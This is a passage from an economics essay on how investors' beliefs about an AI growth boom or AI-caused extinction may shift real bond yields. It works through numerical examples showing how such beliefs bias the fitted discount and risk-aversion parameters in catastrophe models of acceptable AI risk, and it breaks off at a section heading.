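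In the running example, an extra pound after 30 years of 10% growth is worth about 2% of what it would be worth after normal growth. To cancel the effect on the rate, new goods would have to make that pound about 46 times as useful as it would be without them. If they made it ten times as useful, the 30-year rate would still rise by 0.57 points instead of 0.73.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* judged that new goods have "significantly mitigated but not overturned" the tendency for extra money to matter less as people get richer. An estimate of γ based on past growth should already reflect the usual flow of new goods. The argument therefore matters only if AI makes that flow unusually large relative to the growth it brings.

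New goods don't benefit people who have died, so fear of extinction raises rates just as before. Likewise, if people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, a boom that raises everyone's consumption equally gives them no reason to save less, but the risk of extinction still does. To the extent that either assumption holds, expecting a boom and expecting extinction no longer affect bond prices alike, and fear of extinction would have to account for more of any rise in rates due to AI.

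### Saving to own a share of AI

People who expect AI to take over their work might save more if wealth will determine who owns the machines. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), this extra saving occurs alongside much higher interest rates.

In his model, transformative AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives and raises growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. The wages that workers used to earn now go to whoever controls the AI, and in the baseline case each household's share is proportional to the capital it owns on that day. Maresca sets γ at 1 and takes the likely arrival dates from two sources: the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting website Metaculus. The first-year interest rates are:

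| | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's dates, no competition for AI | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra's dates, shares proportional to wealth | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus dates, no competition for AI | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus dates, shares proportional to wealth | 16.34% | 12.47% |

Without beliefs about AI, all these rates would be about 2.8%. Expected growth alone hardly affects the one-year rate, since AI is unlikely to arrive within a year, but it adds three or four percentage points to the 30-year rate. Competition then more than triples the one-year rate.

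Bonds pay so much because they don't count towards a household's share of AI. A household could borrow, buy capital with the money and claim a larger share when AI arrives, so the interest rate has to be well above the ordinary return on capital to deter this. The households in the model are identical, so they all save more and none gets ahead. The pricing equation still holds, because households that save most of their income consume very little now and expect their consumption to rise steeply, which implies a high rate. A modeller who put past growth into the equation would wrongly attribute the high rate to impatience instead of competition for shares of AI.

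The size of the effect is hard to believe. In the model, households start out saving about 80% of output, which Maresca calls "admittedly extreme", and he expects real behaviour to be more moderate. The result also depends heavily on treating bonds differently from capital. If AI income went to the wealthy in general, including bondholders, the same race would make bonds more attractive and tend to lower their yields.

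Safe rates are lower in Maresca's own 2026 model, in which AI favours people who hold risky assets, and in one by Ricardo Caballero, in which the gains go to households that save heavily. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that AI could lower Treasury yields by making government debt safer. The economist Scott Sumner doubts the assumptions about income distribution in models where an AI boom lowers rates.

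### Whether people spend more when they expect doom

Some readers doubt that anyone would respond to the threat of extinction by spending more. A person who borrows heavily because she expects the world to end soon will be ruined if it doesn't. She will face the consequences of her choice only if she survives, so she might do better to plan for that case and keep saving.

In the pricing equation, the saver still puts money aside for the futures in which she survives, but gives them slightly less weight because they may not happen. A 20% chance of extinction within 30 years is a hazard of 0.74% a year. If interest rates stayed the same, a saver with γ = 1.5 would then plan for her consumption to grow about half a percentage point more slowly each year. She would spend somewhat more now, but would not need to go into debt.

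Chow and colleagues also describe evidence that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment there, people invested more in crops and livestock when they learned that they were likely to live longer than they had thought. People who find out early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

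These studies concern individual deaths, and someone who expects to die young may still save for her children. Extinction removes that motive too, so the effect on saving could be larger. But AIDS and Huntington's disease are part of daily life for the people in the studies, while extinction from AI may seem too remote or strange to affect how much people save. A few papers found that during the Cold War, people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less, but Chow and colleagues think this literature has severe limitations as evidence on extinction.

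The prospect of extinction can affect the rate even if not all households think about it. Chow and colleagues cite a model in which consumers ignore the future entirely but investors in financial markets look ahead, and expected events still move interest rates. But bond investors would have to take the danger seriously enough to trade on it.

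## Tracing the effect on the fitted parameters and on the risk a model accepts

If bond investors do trade on their beliefs about AI, the interest rate has an AI component. Call it a. Leaving aside other extinction hazards, the observed rate is

r = ρ + γg + a

where g is ordinary growth. A modeller who forgets about AI solves r = ρ + γg instead, so a ends up in whichever parameter she solves for. If she takes γ from elsewhere and solves for ρ, she gets

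fitted ρ = r − γg = ρ + a

If she takes ρ from elsewhere and solves for γ, she gets

fitted γ = (r − ρ) / g = γ + a/g

Growth is a small number, so dividing by it can turn a modest distortion of the interest rate into a large error in γ. A distortion of 0.3 percentage points shifts γ by 0.2 if growth is 1.5%, and by 0.3 if growth is 1%.

Suppose people's true ρ is 0.5%, their true γ is 1.5 and ordinary growth is 1.5%. Without AI, the rate would be 0.5% + 2.25% = 2.75%. But investors see the 20% chance of an AI boom from the previous section, which adds 0.73 points to a 30-year rate. The modeller therefore observes 3.48%. If the modeller holds γ at 1.5 and solves for ρ, the result is 3.48% − 2.25% = 1.23%, more than twice the true value. If the modeller holds ρ at 0.5% and solves for γ, the result is (3.48 − 0.5) / 1.5 = 1.99.

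Neither result looks wrong, because a ρ of 1.23% is close to the 1% that Jones assumes, and a γ of 1.99 is almost exactly the 2 he uses in his work on safety spending. The modeller could easily take this agreement as confirmation of the calibration.

### From the parameters to the tolerated risk

A simplified version of Jones's growth-against-extinction model shows the effect of these errors. It assumes that births and deaths balance, AI doesn't lengthen lives, and any extinction happens when society adopts AI. If humanity survives, AI permanently raises growth from 1.5% to 10% a year. Wellbeing again takes the form ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

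Set today's consumption to 1 and choose ū so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. That makes ū equal to 6 + 1/(γ−1). Averaging wellbeing over the whole future, with later years discounted at ρ, then gives a short formula:

average wellbeing = 6 + g / (ρ + (γ−1)g)

The 6 is wellbeing today, and the fraction is what growth adds to it. Putting these averages into Jones's formula gives

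tolerated risk = 1 − (average wellbeing at 1.5% growth) / (average wellbeing at 10% growth)

With the true parameters, average wellbeing without AI is 6 + 1.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 7.20. With AI it is 6 + 10/(0.5 + 5) = 7.82. The tolerated risk is 1 − 7.20/7.82, or 7.9%.

The next table repeats the calculation with the wrong parameters for two cases, one in which beliefs about AI raise the interest rate by 0.73 percentage points and one in which they lower it by 0.3 points, to 2.45%.

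| AI component and parameter solved for | ρ | γ | Average wellbeing without AI | Average wellbeing with AI | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.5% | 1.5 | 7.20 | 7.82 | 7.9% |
| +0.73, solving for ρ | 1.23% | 1.5 | 6.76 | 7.61 | 11.1% |
| +0.73, solving for γ | 0.5% | 1.99 | 6.76 | 6.96 | 3.0% |
| −0.3, solving for ρ | 0.2% | 1.5 | 7.58 | 7.92 | 4.3% |
| −0.3, solving for γ | 0.5% | 1.3 | 7.58 | 8.86 | 14.4% |

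These differences are large enough to reverse a decision. If the modeller thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, the true preferences favour adopting it, but she would reject it if she had put the 0.73 points into γ. If she thinks the chance is 10%, the true preferences are against adopting it, but she would go ahead if she had put the 0.73 points into ρ. Near the true values, each 0.1 percentage points of AI component raises the tolerated risk by about 0.8 points if put into ρ and lowers it by about 1.2 points if put into γ.

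Published work gives some idea of whether components of this size are realistic. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate the growth that would justify technology companies' spending on AI. They find expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk, and calculate that this raises the safe rate by about half a percentage point. In the example, a component of 0.5 points would give a tolerated risk of 10.6% through ρ or 3.9% through γ. But their estimate reflects the beliefs implied by corporate investment, which bond investors may not share.

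Bond prices give some support to the negative case. Christensen and Rudebusch found that four estimates of the long-run real rate fell by a cumulative 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over the days around major AI model releases, with an average fall of 0.28. This suggests that a modeller should be prepared for a negative component, though it doesn't measure the whole component because beliefs about AI may also have moved rates on other days.

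### Why the same distortion pushes the answer both ways

Both fits to the 3.48% rate give an average wellbeing of 6.76 in the future without AI. The formula's denominator, ρ + (γ−1)g, equals the fitted rate minus ordinary growth, so any pair of ρ and γ that reproduces the rate gives the same figure.

The two calibrations differ for the future with AI because γ then multiplies growth of 10% instead of 1.5%. Putting the 0.73 points into ρ adds 0.73 points to the denominator at any growth rate, while putting them into γ raises γ by 0.49, which adds 0.49 × 10%, or almost five points, when growth is 10%.

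With the higher ρ, people seem to care less about the distant future, when ordinary growth would have made them rich anyway. The AI boom makes them rich sooner, so its benefits lose less value. AI's advantage over ordinary growth increases from 0.62 to 0.85 units of wellbeing, and people accept more risk to get it. With the higher γ, they seem to get little from being very rich. The advantage shrinks to 0.21 units, although they would still lose nearly seven units from extinction.

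A negative component reverses both effects. A ρ that is too low makes people seem more willing to wait for ordinary growth than they are, and a γ that is too low makes a boom look more valuable than it is.

In this example, an error in ρ can raise the tolerated risk to at most 11.9%, which happens when the fitted ρ is about 2.25%. At higher values of ρ the tolerated risk falls, because very impatient people put little value on a boom that takes a few decades to make them rich. A downward error in γ can raise the tolerated risk far more. If beliefs about AI lowered the interest rate by 0.75 percentage points, the modeller would get a γ of exactly 1 and a tolerated risk of 65%.

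The tolerated risk also depends on the choice of bond. If investors expect any boom to start at once, the same beliefs add 1.56 points to a ten-year rate, twice as much as to a 30-year rate. Fitting to the ten-year bond would give a tolerated risk of 11.9% through ρ or 1.4% through γ.

If the modeller adjusts both parameters, the errors can offset each other. For example, a ρ of 1.01% and a γ of 1.65 are both wrong, but together they also reproduce the 3.48% rate and give the correct tolerated risk of 7.9%.

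Whether too high a ρ raises or lowers the risk a model accepts also depends on the assumed effects of AI. In Jones's own calibration with γ at 2 and 10% growth, adding 0.73 points to the discount rate raises the tolerated risk only from 4.9% to 5.3%. If AI also halves mortality, the same increase lowers the tolerated risk from 29% to 23%, because many of the extra years of life are far in the future and an impatient planner gives them little weight.

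### Counting the fear of extinction twice

If the rate is high because investors see a 20% chance of extinction within 30 years, that risk adds 0.74 percentage points to the rate, almost the same amount as the chance of a boom adds. Solving for ρ then gives 1.24%.

Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving for 30 years, so wellbeing in year 30 should get 80% of the weight it would get from impatience alone. If the modeller also adds an explicit extinction hazard of 0.74% a year, wellbeing in year 30 gets only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of that weight, as if the chance of extinction were 36%.

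The tolerated-risk calculation has no explicit yearly hazard, because it solves for the extinction risk at adoption. Investors' fear of AI still affects the answer through ρ, because the modeller discounts both futures for the danger of AI, including the one in which society never adopts it. This lowers the calculated value of the future without AI, so the tolerated risk rises to about 11%.

A discount rate of 1.24% is a mistake here if society could avoid the danger by not adopting AI, because the hazard then doesn't belong in the future without AI. If another country would build the same dangerous AI anyway, the hazard exists in both futures and should reduce the weight of both. In that case, the modeller would be wrong to call the whole 1.24% impatience, but her total discount rate would be right as long as she didn't add the hazard again.

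### Counting the hope of growth twice

If investors instead expect a boom and the modeller solves for γ, the boom affects her model twice. She includes it explicitly as the reward for taking the risk, but it has also raised the γ she uses to value that reward, so she undervalues it. In the example, investors' optimism lowers the tolerated risk from 7.9% to 3.0%.

If she had solved for ρ, she would have got 11.1% from the same optimism. Since optimism and fear raise the rate by nearly the same amount, the size and direction of her error depend mostly on which parameter she solves for. If she knows which belief moved the rate, she knows what she has counted twice, but not whether the tolerated risk is too high or too low.

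Some beliefs about AI distort the fit without being double counted. In Maresca's 2025 model, competition for shares of AI pushes interest rates up. A catastrophe model that leaves out this competition doesn't count it twice, but the fitted ρ is still too high, and the tolerated risk is wrong by as much as if fear or hope had caused the same rise in rates.

### When beliefs about AI leave no trace

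The effects of beliefs about AI on the interest rate can also cancel out. In the previous section, savers saw a 20% chance of a boom and a 5% chance of lasting decline, and the AI component of their rate was only 0.01 points. Fitting ρ to that rate gives 0.51%, and the tolerated risk is 8.0%, almost exactly right.

That accuracy lasts only while investors hold both beliefs. If they stop fearing decline, the component returns to 0.73 points and the modeller gets the errors in the table. If they stop hoping for a boom but still fear decline, the component becomes −0.58 points. Solving for γ then gives 1.11 and a tolerated risk of 33%. Solving for ρ gives a slightly negative number, and the calculation fails because the discounted future adds up to infinity. A change in investors' forecasts would therefore look like a change in their preferences.

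Some evidence from the bond market points to opposing effects. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by the economist Daniel Björkegren, compared releases of open AI models, which anyone can download and run, with releases of closed models, which developers keep private. Bond yields rose around the open releases and fell around the closed ones. If both movements reflect beliefs about AI, a modeller who looks only at the net change in yields will underestimate how much AI matters to investors.

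Masking can also happen without cancellation, when a modeller wrongly attributes a lower rate to patience. In the −0.3 case, she gets a ρ of 0.2%. This is low but close to the 0.1% that the Stern Review used for discounting, so she has no obvious reason to suspect that expectations about AI lowered the rate.

The lower rate might have little to do with how people value consumption. If AI makes government debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, investors may accept a lower yield because they have become more optimistic about growth. A modeller who solved for ρ would then mistake optimism about growth for patience and make her model more cautious about AI.

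Expectations about AI may show up more clearly in other prices than in the safe rate. In the model of unequal households described on Marginal Revolution, AI has a muted effect on bond yields, but the extra return that investors require on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. In that case, a calibration based only on bonds would miss most of the evidence that investors were pricing in AI.

### Whether an internally consistent model avoids the problem

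A modeller might reply that using one interest rate twice is harmless if the model is internally consistent. Economists routinely fit parameters to observations and then use the same model to study a new policy. Letting the rate inform both the preferences and the account of AI is fine if a single set of equations explains everything.

She is right if the question doesn't depend on how much of the rate reflects preferences and how much reflects beliefs. Suppose she wants to value a safe payment of £1 due in 30 years. At 3.48% it is worth 35p today, and every fit in the example that matches the rate gives that value. The payment is too small to change anyone's prospects, so the beliefs behind the rate still apply. The same reasoning explains why the split between ρ and γ mattered so little in Nordhaus's climate calculations.

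She is also right if she includes AI when she fits the parameters and uses the probabilities that investors actually had in mind. In the example, she would subtract 0.73 points for AI and 2.25 points for ordinary growth from 3.48%, which leaves the true ρ of 0.5%.

But fitting the parameters without AI and adding it afterwards is inconsistent. She can check this by putting investors' beliefs into the finished model and recalculating the rate. With a ρ of 1.23%, she gets 1.23% + 2.25% + 0.73% = 4.21%, and with a γ of 1.99, she gets 4.22%, rather than the 3.48% she started from. Her model also implies a rate of 3.48% in a world where everyone knows AI will never arrive, when the right figure is 2.75%. This second error matters most for the tolerated risk, because the calculation compares a future with AI to one without it.

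A model can pass this check and still be wrong. Suppose a modeler thinks the chance of a boom is 5%, while investors think it is 20%. If she uses her own probability in the fit, she subtracts 0.17 percentage points instead of 0.73 and gets a ρ of 1.06%. Her model reproduces the observed rate exactly, but only because the higher ρ makes up for the difference between her beliefs and the market's. The tolerated risk is then 10.7% instead of 7.9%.

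Consistency also cannot separate ρ from γ. Even if she removed the AI component perfectly and recovered the rate of 2.75%, many pairs of values would fit it, including a ρ of 1.1% with a γ of 1.1 and a ρ of 0.2% with a γ of 1.7. The tolerated risk is 33% for the first pair and 2.6% for the second, a wider range than any in the table. She needs evidence about γ from outside the bond market whether or not AI has affected the rate.

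That evidence has to concern the right kind of choice, because γ in the usual formula describes both how willing people are to let their consumption vary from year to year and how much they dislike gambles. An interest rate mainly reflects the willingness to let consumption vary, while accepting a risk of extinction in return for a boom also involves the dislike of gambles. Wachter and Wachter separate the two, setting risk aversion at 3 and the willingness to shift consumption over time at a level that corresponds to a γ of 1. In such a model, an AI component in the interest rate would mainly distort the timing parameter, and the modeller could estimate risk aversion separately.

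## Judging from the level of rates and from saving how much AI is priced

An AI component of +0.7 or −0.3 percentage points is enough to change the recommendations drawn from a catastrophe model, so a modeller needs a rough estimate of its size. The obvious approach is to look at the level of real rates and how much people save, and ask whether beliefs about AI could partly explain them.

### Real yields before and after ChatGPT

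American real yields have risen a lot this decade. The daily changes that Christensen and Rudebusch report add up to a rise of about 1.6 percentage points in the ten-year TIPS yield between the start of 2020 and September 2025. Since that yield was 2.06% in July 2025, it can't have been far above zero at the end of 2019. The ten-year and 30-year yields were both about 1.6% at the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

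The ten-year yield had reached 2.36% by 13 July 2026, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026). The 30-year yield was 2.58% in December 2025 and 2.66% in April 2026, according to monthly figures in ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), and Wachter and Wachter give 2.7% for May.

Since the end of 2022, the ten-year yield has risen by about 0.8 points and the 30-year yield by about 1.1. This is mild evidence against investors having started to price in an immediate AI boom. If they had come to see a 20% chance of one, the ten-year yield should have risen about twice as much as the 30-year yield. A boom expected only in 20 years' time would raise the 30-year yield alone. The actual pattern looks more like the second case, but the Federal Reserve's plans for the next few years affect the ten-year yield more, and investors may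 want a larger premium for holding very long bonds.

Basil Halperin, one of Chow's co-authors, told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that the 30-year rate was then the highest in 20 or 25 years. But he thought it was still within historical norms, and far below what it would be if markets shared the expectations about AI of people in San Francisco.

### Growth forecasts and real rates across countries

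Halperin's reading assumes that real rates rise when people expect faster growth. Chow and colleagues tested this in the November 2023 version of their paper, using yields on inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries. For a wider sample, they took ordinary ten-year government bond yields and subtracted the inflation that professional forecasters expected over the next decade. The forecasts came from the firm Consensus Economics, whose surveys cover growth and inflation in 89 countries. Some of the governments might default, so Chow and colleagues used the price of default insurance to remove that risk from the yields.

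Where forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, real rates were about 0.6 points higher in the inflation-linked sample and about 0.2 points higher in the wider one. Chow and colleagues trust changes over time more than levels, because their correction for default risk is rough. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by a point, the real rate rose by 0.53 points on average, with a range of 0.2 to 1 point depending on the bonds and the period.

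This coefficient is γ in the Ramsey rule. A γ of about a half is lower than any value Jones considers, but errors in measuring expectations tend to push such estimates towards zero, so the true γ is probably higher. Chow and colleagues put little weight on the exact value. They wanted to establish that the coefficient is positive, and all 16 of their estimates are positive.

Expected growth, however, accounts for only 27% of the variation in real rates at most, and at most 10% of the variation in their changes. The estimates also come mostly from modest revisions, because Chow and colleagues excluded cases where the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, so applying the result to a jump from 2% growth to 30% is a long extrapolation.

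Chow and colleagues say their finding contradicts some recent work, and they blame how earlier economists measured real rates. Researchers using long historical series, such as Lunsford and West or Borio and his co-authors, estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Old government bonds also carried more default risk. One well-known series shows real rates rising sharply during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders had good reason to fear default. A study that mixes short and long periods can also miss the link, because it holds only over long ones.

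Chow and colleagues also found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, growth has tended to be faster in the 10 to 20 years after long-term real rates were high. If this relationship is taken literally, which they warn against, the American ten-year rate at the end of 2022 implies growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, and the British rate of −0.2% implies 0.7%. The data contain very few independent observations, because the four economies are similar and the decades overlap.

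### What the level of rates can rule out

Chow and colleagues concluded from low real rates that markets don't expect transformative AI soon. This is hard to dispute if "expect" means "confidently expect". If investors were sure of 10% growth for the next 30 years, a modeller would need a ρ of −7.3% to reconcile that belief with a 30-year yield of 2.7%, even with γ at only 1.

Moderate beliefs about AI are harder to detect from the level of rates. Halperin claimed in 2026 that markets aren't predicting a transformation "with any strong degree of confidence", and he added that even 5% growth would be hard to read from interest rates. A 20% chance of a boom adds only 0.73 percentage points to a 30-year rate. To tell whether a yield of 2.7% already includes that increase, we need to know what the yield would be without AI, which depends on ρ and γ. The next table subtracts ρ + γg from 2.7% for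 several sets of preferences, with ordinary growth g at 1.5%.

| Preferences | ρ | γ | Rate without AI | Left over for AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average γ from Chow and colleagues, ρ from the numerical example | 0.5% | 0.53 | 1.3% | +1.4 |
| Stern Review, with its extinction allowance as ρ | 0.1% | 1 | 1.6% | +1.1 |
| True values in the numerical example | 0.5% | 1.5 | 2.75% | −0.05 |
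| Jones, spending on safety | 1% | 2 | 4% | −1.3 |
| Growiec and Prettner, baseline | 3% | 1.5 | 5.25% | −2.55 |

The same yield implies an AI component anywhere from −2.55 to +1.4 points, depending on the values assumed for ρ and γ. The modeller can't use the level of rates to find the AI component unless she already knows ρ and γ, which she is trying to learn from rates.

She could try to set an upper limit. If people had no impatience and γ were 1, ordinary growth would account for 1.5 points of the yield and leave 1.2 for AI. That corresponds to a 30% chance of extinction, or of an immediate boom, within 30 years. But the limit holds only if nothing else is pushing the yield down. If investors accept a point less on Treasury bonds because the bonds are safe and easy to sell, AI could account for another point.

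Chow and colleagues recognise that ageing populations, longer retirements and more integrated capital markets also affect rates, but argue that a shock as large as transformative AI would outweigh everything else. That would be true if investors were nearly certain of the shock, but a component of 0.73 points is smaller than the swings that economists already struggle to explain. In a survey of American forecasters, the expected long-run real rate fell by just over two points before the pandemic and has since risen by one.

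The answer also assumes that AI raises rates, but AI doesn't raise them in the model of unequal households described on Marginal Revolution. Current yields are evidence against the opposite extreme, in which households rush to build up wealth before AI arrives. In the baseline of Maresca's 2025 model, that rush would put the 30-year rate at about 12%.

### Other reasons why rates have risen

If the level of rates is uninformative, the change since investors began taking AI seriously may be more useful, because ρ and γ probably haven't changed much in a few years, although other things that affect rates have.

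Christensen and Rudebusch study the natural rate of interest, or r*, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances have passed. They produce four estimates from bond prices, using statistical models to remove the extra yield that investors want for holding long bonds and, in two of the four, for holding bonds that are hard to sell. Between the start of 2020 and September 2025, these estimates rose by roughly 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, while the ten-year TIPS yield rose by about 1.6. On these figures, a higher expected long-run rate accounts for between a fifth and a little over half of the rise in the yield. The rest comes from expected Federal Reserve policy over the next few years and the extra yield for holding the bonds. A modeller who fits ρ to the raw yield would count that extra yield as impatience.

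Christensen and Rudebusch looked for the causes of the rise in r*. They added up its movements over the three days around each of 52 pieces of news about the federal budget, including cost estimates for new laws and the election result that gave the Democrats control of the Senate in 2021. The four estimates of r* had risen by an average of 1.16 points from their lows in 2020 or 2021. Budget news accounted for 0.23 points, about a fifth of the rise, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates fell by an average of 0.23 points around Federal Reserve meetings, and they also fell around releases of AI models. None of these three kinds of event explains the rise, which Christensen and Rudebusch call a puzzle.

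Their null result on AI is weaker evidence than it may seem because, as they acknowledge, investors may learn about AI gradually, through company earnings calls, rumours and seeing people use it, which would spread the effect over ordinary days. The timing of the rise in r* is better evidence against AI as the cause. The rise was concentrated between 2021 and 2023, but few investors had reason to think about AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Google searches for "artificial intelligence" were low until then. AI can hardly have caused the part of the rise that came before ChatGPT.

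Government debt may have raised rates more than the budget-news test suggests. The Congressional Budget Office's ten-year-ahead projection of federal debt has risen by about 20% of GDP since 2020. Over the same budget-news days, the yield on ordinary ten-year Treasury bonds rose by about 0.65 points, far more than r* did, possibly because investors want a larger reward for holding long bonds when the government issues more of them. Estimates of the effect of debt vary widely. An influential 2009 study found that an increase of 1% of GDP in the projected deficit raises long-term real rates by about 0.25 points, while a recent literature survey gives 0.01 to 0.06.

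Companies' current spending on AI also affects interest rates. Halperin thinks borrowing for data centres is probably pushing rates up already. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, agrees that it puts upward pressure on rates but finds that lower investment in housing offsets this for now. If data-centre construction only replaces house building, savers don't have to supply more money in total, so rates are less likely to rise.

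The last productivity boom offers a rough comparison. From the mid-1990s, American output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, up from 1.7%. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, points out that real rates rose during that boom from a higher level than today's. An investor told him that the share prices of AI companies imply 1.5 points of extra productivity growth a year for the next five to ten years. Using Chow and colleagues' estimate of 0.53, ten years of that extra growth would raise the ten-year real rate by about 0.8 points, as much as it has risen since the end of 2022. Ordinary optimism about AI could therefore explain the whole rise, but so could debt and monetary policy together.

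### Technology companies' spending

Wachter and Wachter start from corporate investment instead of bonds. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter use this spending to work out how much the companies' managers must expect in return.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, the amount of equipment an AI company wants is proportional to how productive the equipment is. The five companies' 2022 investment implies that they owned about $620 billion of equipment. Their actual and planned spending for 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, part of which replaces equipment that wears out. For the rest to pay off, productivity in the AI sector must have risen by a factor of about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.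 AI adds 5% to GDP if neither jump happens, 20% if one does and 58% if both do.

The expected long-run growth of about 7% a year comes from share prices. Wachter and Wachter take the 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7%, add 5% for the risk of holding shares, and round up to a required return of 8%. Dividends supply about 1 percentage point of that, so they infer that investors expect dividends to grow by 7% a year. This implies a 4% chance of a productivity jump in each year after 2030.

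The 7% growth estimate is fragile because it leaves out the cash American companies return by buying back their own shares. If buybacks came to 1.5% of market value a year, the same calculation would give growth of about 5.5%. The estimate also depends on the bond market, since each extra percentage point on the TIPS yield raises it by a point.

Even so, growth of 7% and a real yield of 2.7% are less contradictory than they look. The next table shows the safe rate in Wachter and Wachter's model before AI and in the limiting case where AI makes up the whole economy. In that case, each jump nearly doubles consumption, and together the jumps add about 3.7 percentage points to expected yearly growth.

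| Risk aversion | Safe rate before AI | Safe rate with AI | Rise in the safe rate, in points | Rise in the extra return on shares, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 3.77% | 4.79% | 1.02 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.53 | 3.14 |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.08 | 3.59 |

If the extra growth were certain, the safe rate would rise by the full 3.7 points. But no jump arrives in 96 years out of 100, and cautious savers plan mainly for those years, so they still want safe bonds. Most of the effect shows up in shares, which pay off in the good years when people need the money least. The same reasoning limited the effect of a 20% chance of a boom to 0.73 points, though here savers are more averse to risk.

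Wachter and Wachter add that faster growth would make American government debt easier to repay. Two extra percentage points of growth a year would shrink the ratio of existing debt to GDP from about 120% to 65% over 30 years. They think this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in the safe rate, which would leave 0.1 to 0.3 points of the half-point rise they get with risk aversion at 3.

The two markets may also reflect different beliefs. Five companies' investment reflects the beliefs of a few managers, who may be too optimistic, as telecom companies were when they laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each company may also be spending in the hope of winning a market that they can't all win. Bond investors who think either is true would have no reason to ask for a higher rate.

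### Whether expecting catastrophe changes saving

Some modellers fit ρ and γ to saving as well as to interest rates, and beliefs about AI could distort those fits too. There is reasonable evidence that people save less when they expect to die early. The strongest comes from the Malawian studies of AIDS treatment and life expectancy, because the researchers could compare people whose prospects had improved for reasons outside their control. In American survey data, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that people who were pessimistic about their own survival saved a smaller share of their income, even after controlling for risk attitudes, cognitive ability and socioeconomic background. This correlation may not be causal, since people in poor health may both expect to die early and have medical bills that prevent them from saving.

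Threats to a whole population are more like the threat from AI, but researchers have studied them less. Chow and colleagues know of one notable exception, a study of Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, when deaths in childbirth fell suddenly. For each extra year of life expectancy, time spent in education rose by 3%. Unlike people who fear extinction, the women in that study were planning for a future that would exist whether or not they lived to see it.

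Fear of nuclear war comes nearest. Joel Slemrod and Bruce Russett studied it in three ways:

- a 1990 survey of 431 Americans, which compared their saving with how likely they thought nuclear war was
- the American private saving rate over the course of the Cold War, set against opinion polls on the risk of war and against the Doomsday Clock, on which a group of scientists shows how close they think the world is to catastrophe
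- national saving rates in 19 rich countries in the 1980s, set against how likely people there thought war was

Reports of the results conflict. The 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues says greater fear went with higher saving in the first two comparisons and lower saving in the third. Their earlier forum essay says greater fear went with lower saving. The 2023 wording is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the argument it is meant to support and because the title of Russett and Slemrod's 1993 article links diminished expectations of nuclear war to increased personal savings.

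Higher saving wouldn't be absurd, however. Many people would survive a nuclear war but be poorer afterwards, and someone who expects to be among them has a reason to save. Chow and colleagues similarly say that nuclear war may have more in common with an economic disaster than with extinction. In any case, a study of share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico during the Cuban Missile Crisis concluded that investors saw very little risk that either side would use its nuclear weapons.

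None of these studies gives a number that a modeller could turn into an AI component. At most, they make it plausible that a fear people actually hold would lower their saving. The best evidence would come from asking the same households what they expect from AI and how much they save, and following them as their expectations change.

National saving figures are a poor substitute, because the two ways AI raises interest rates have opposite effects on saving. When households want to save less, the rate rises and saving falls, but when companies want to invest more, the rate rises and draws in more saving. If both happen, total saving may hardly move. Christensen and Rudebusch looked at saving rates to help explain why r* fell around AI releases, and found no support there for any of the explanations they considered.

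### A range for the AI component

The change in yields since late 2022 gives the most usable upper limit on the AI component. If that component was close to zero before ChatGPT, and AI caused the entire rise since then, it now adds about 1.1 points to the 30-year yield. This overstates AI's effect, because debt and monetary policy must have contributed a lot to the rise. Wachter and Wachter reach a component of half a point with moderate risk aversion. That would mean AI caused almost half of the rise, which is possible but already a strong claim.

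The best evidence that expectations about AI have lowered rates is the average fall of 0.28 points in r* around AI model releases. The true AI component could be even lower if AI news also reduced yields on other days, but nothing in the level of rates or in saving suggests that it is.

A range of −0.3 to +1 percentage point therefore seems fair for AI's effect on the 30-year yield, with values between zero and 0.5 the most plausible. An effect of +1 point would mean that investors see about a one-in-four chance of an immediate boom, or the same chance of extinction within 30 years. If they expect a boom to begin only in year 20, it would mean they see a more than one-in-three chance of that boom.

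In the simplified version of Jones's model, an AI component of +1 percentage point in interest rates would raise the tolerated risk from 7.9% to 11.6% if the modeller solves for ρ, and lower it to 2.3% if she solves for γ.

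## Reading bond yields around AI model releases

The level of a yield depends on both investors' preferences and their beliefs, but people don't become more patient in the few weeks around a model release. If real rates consistently move in one direction when AI news arrives, the cause is probably a change in beliefs about AI. The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper is the most thorough attempt to measure this movement. It finds that long-term yields fall around major releases, although the pricing equation predicts a rise if investors start to expect either faster growth or a greater danger of extinction.

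### Thirty releases from four labs

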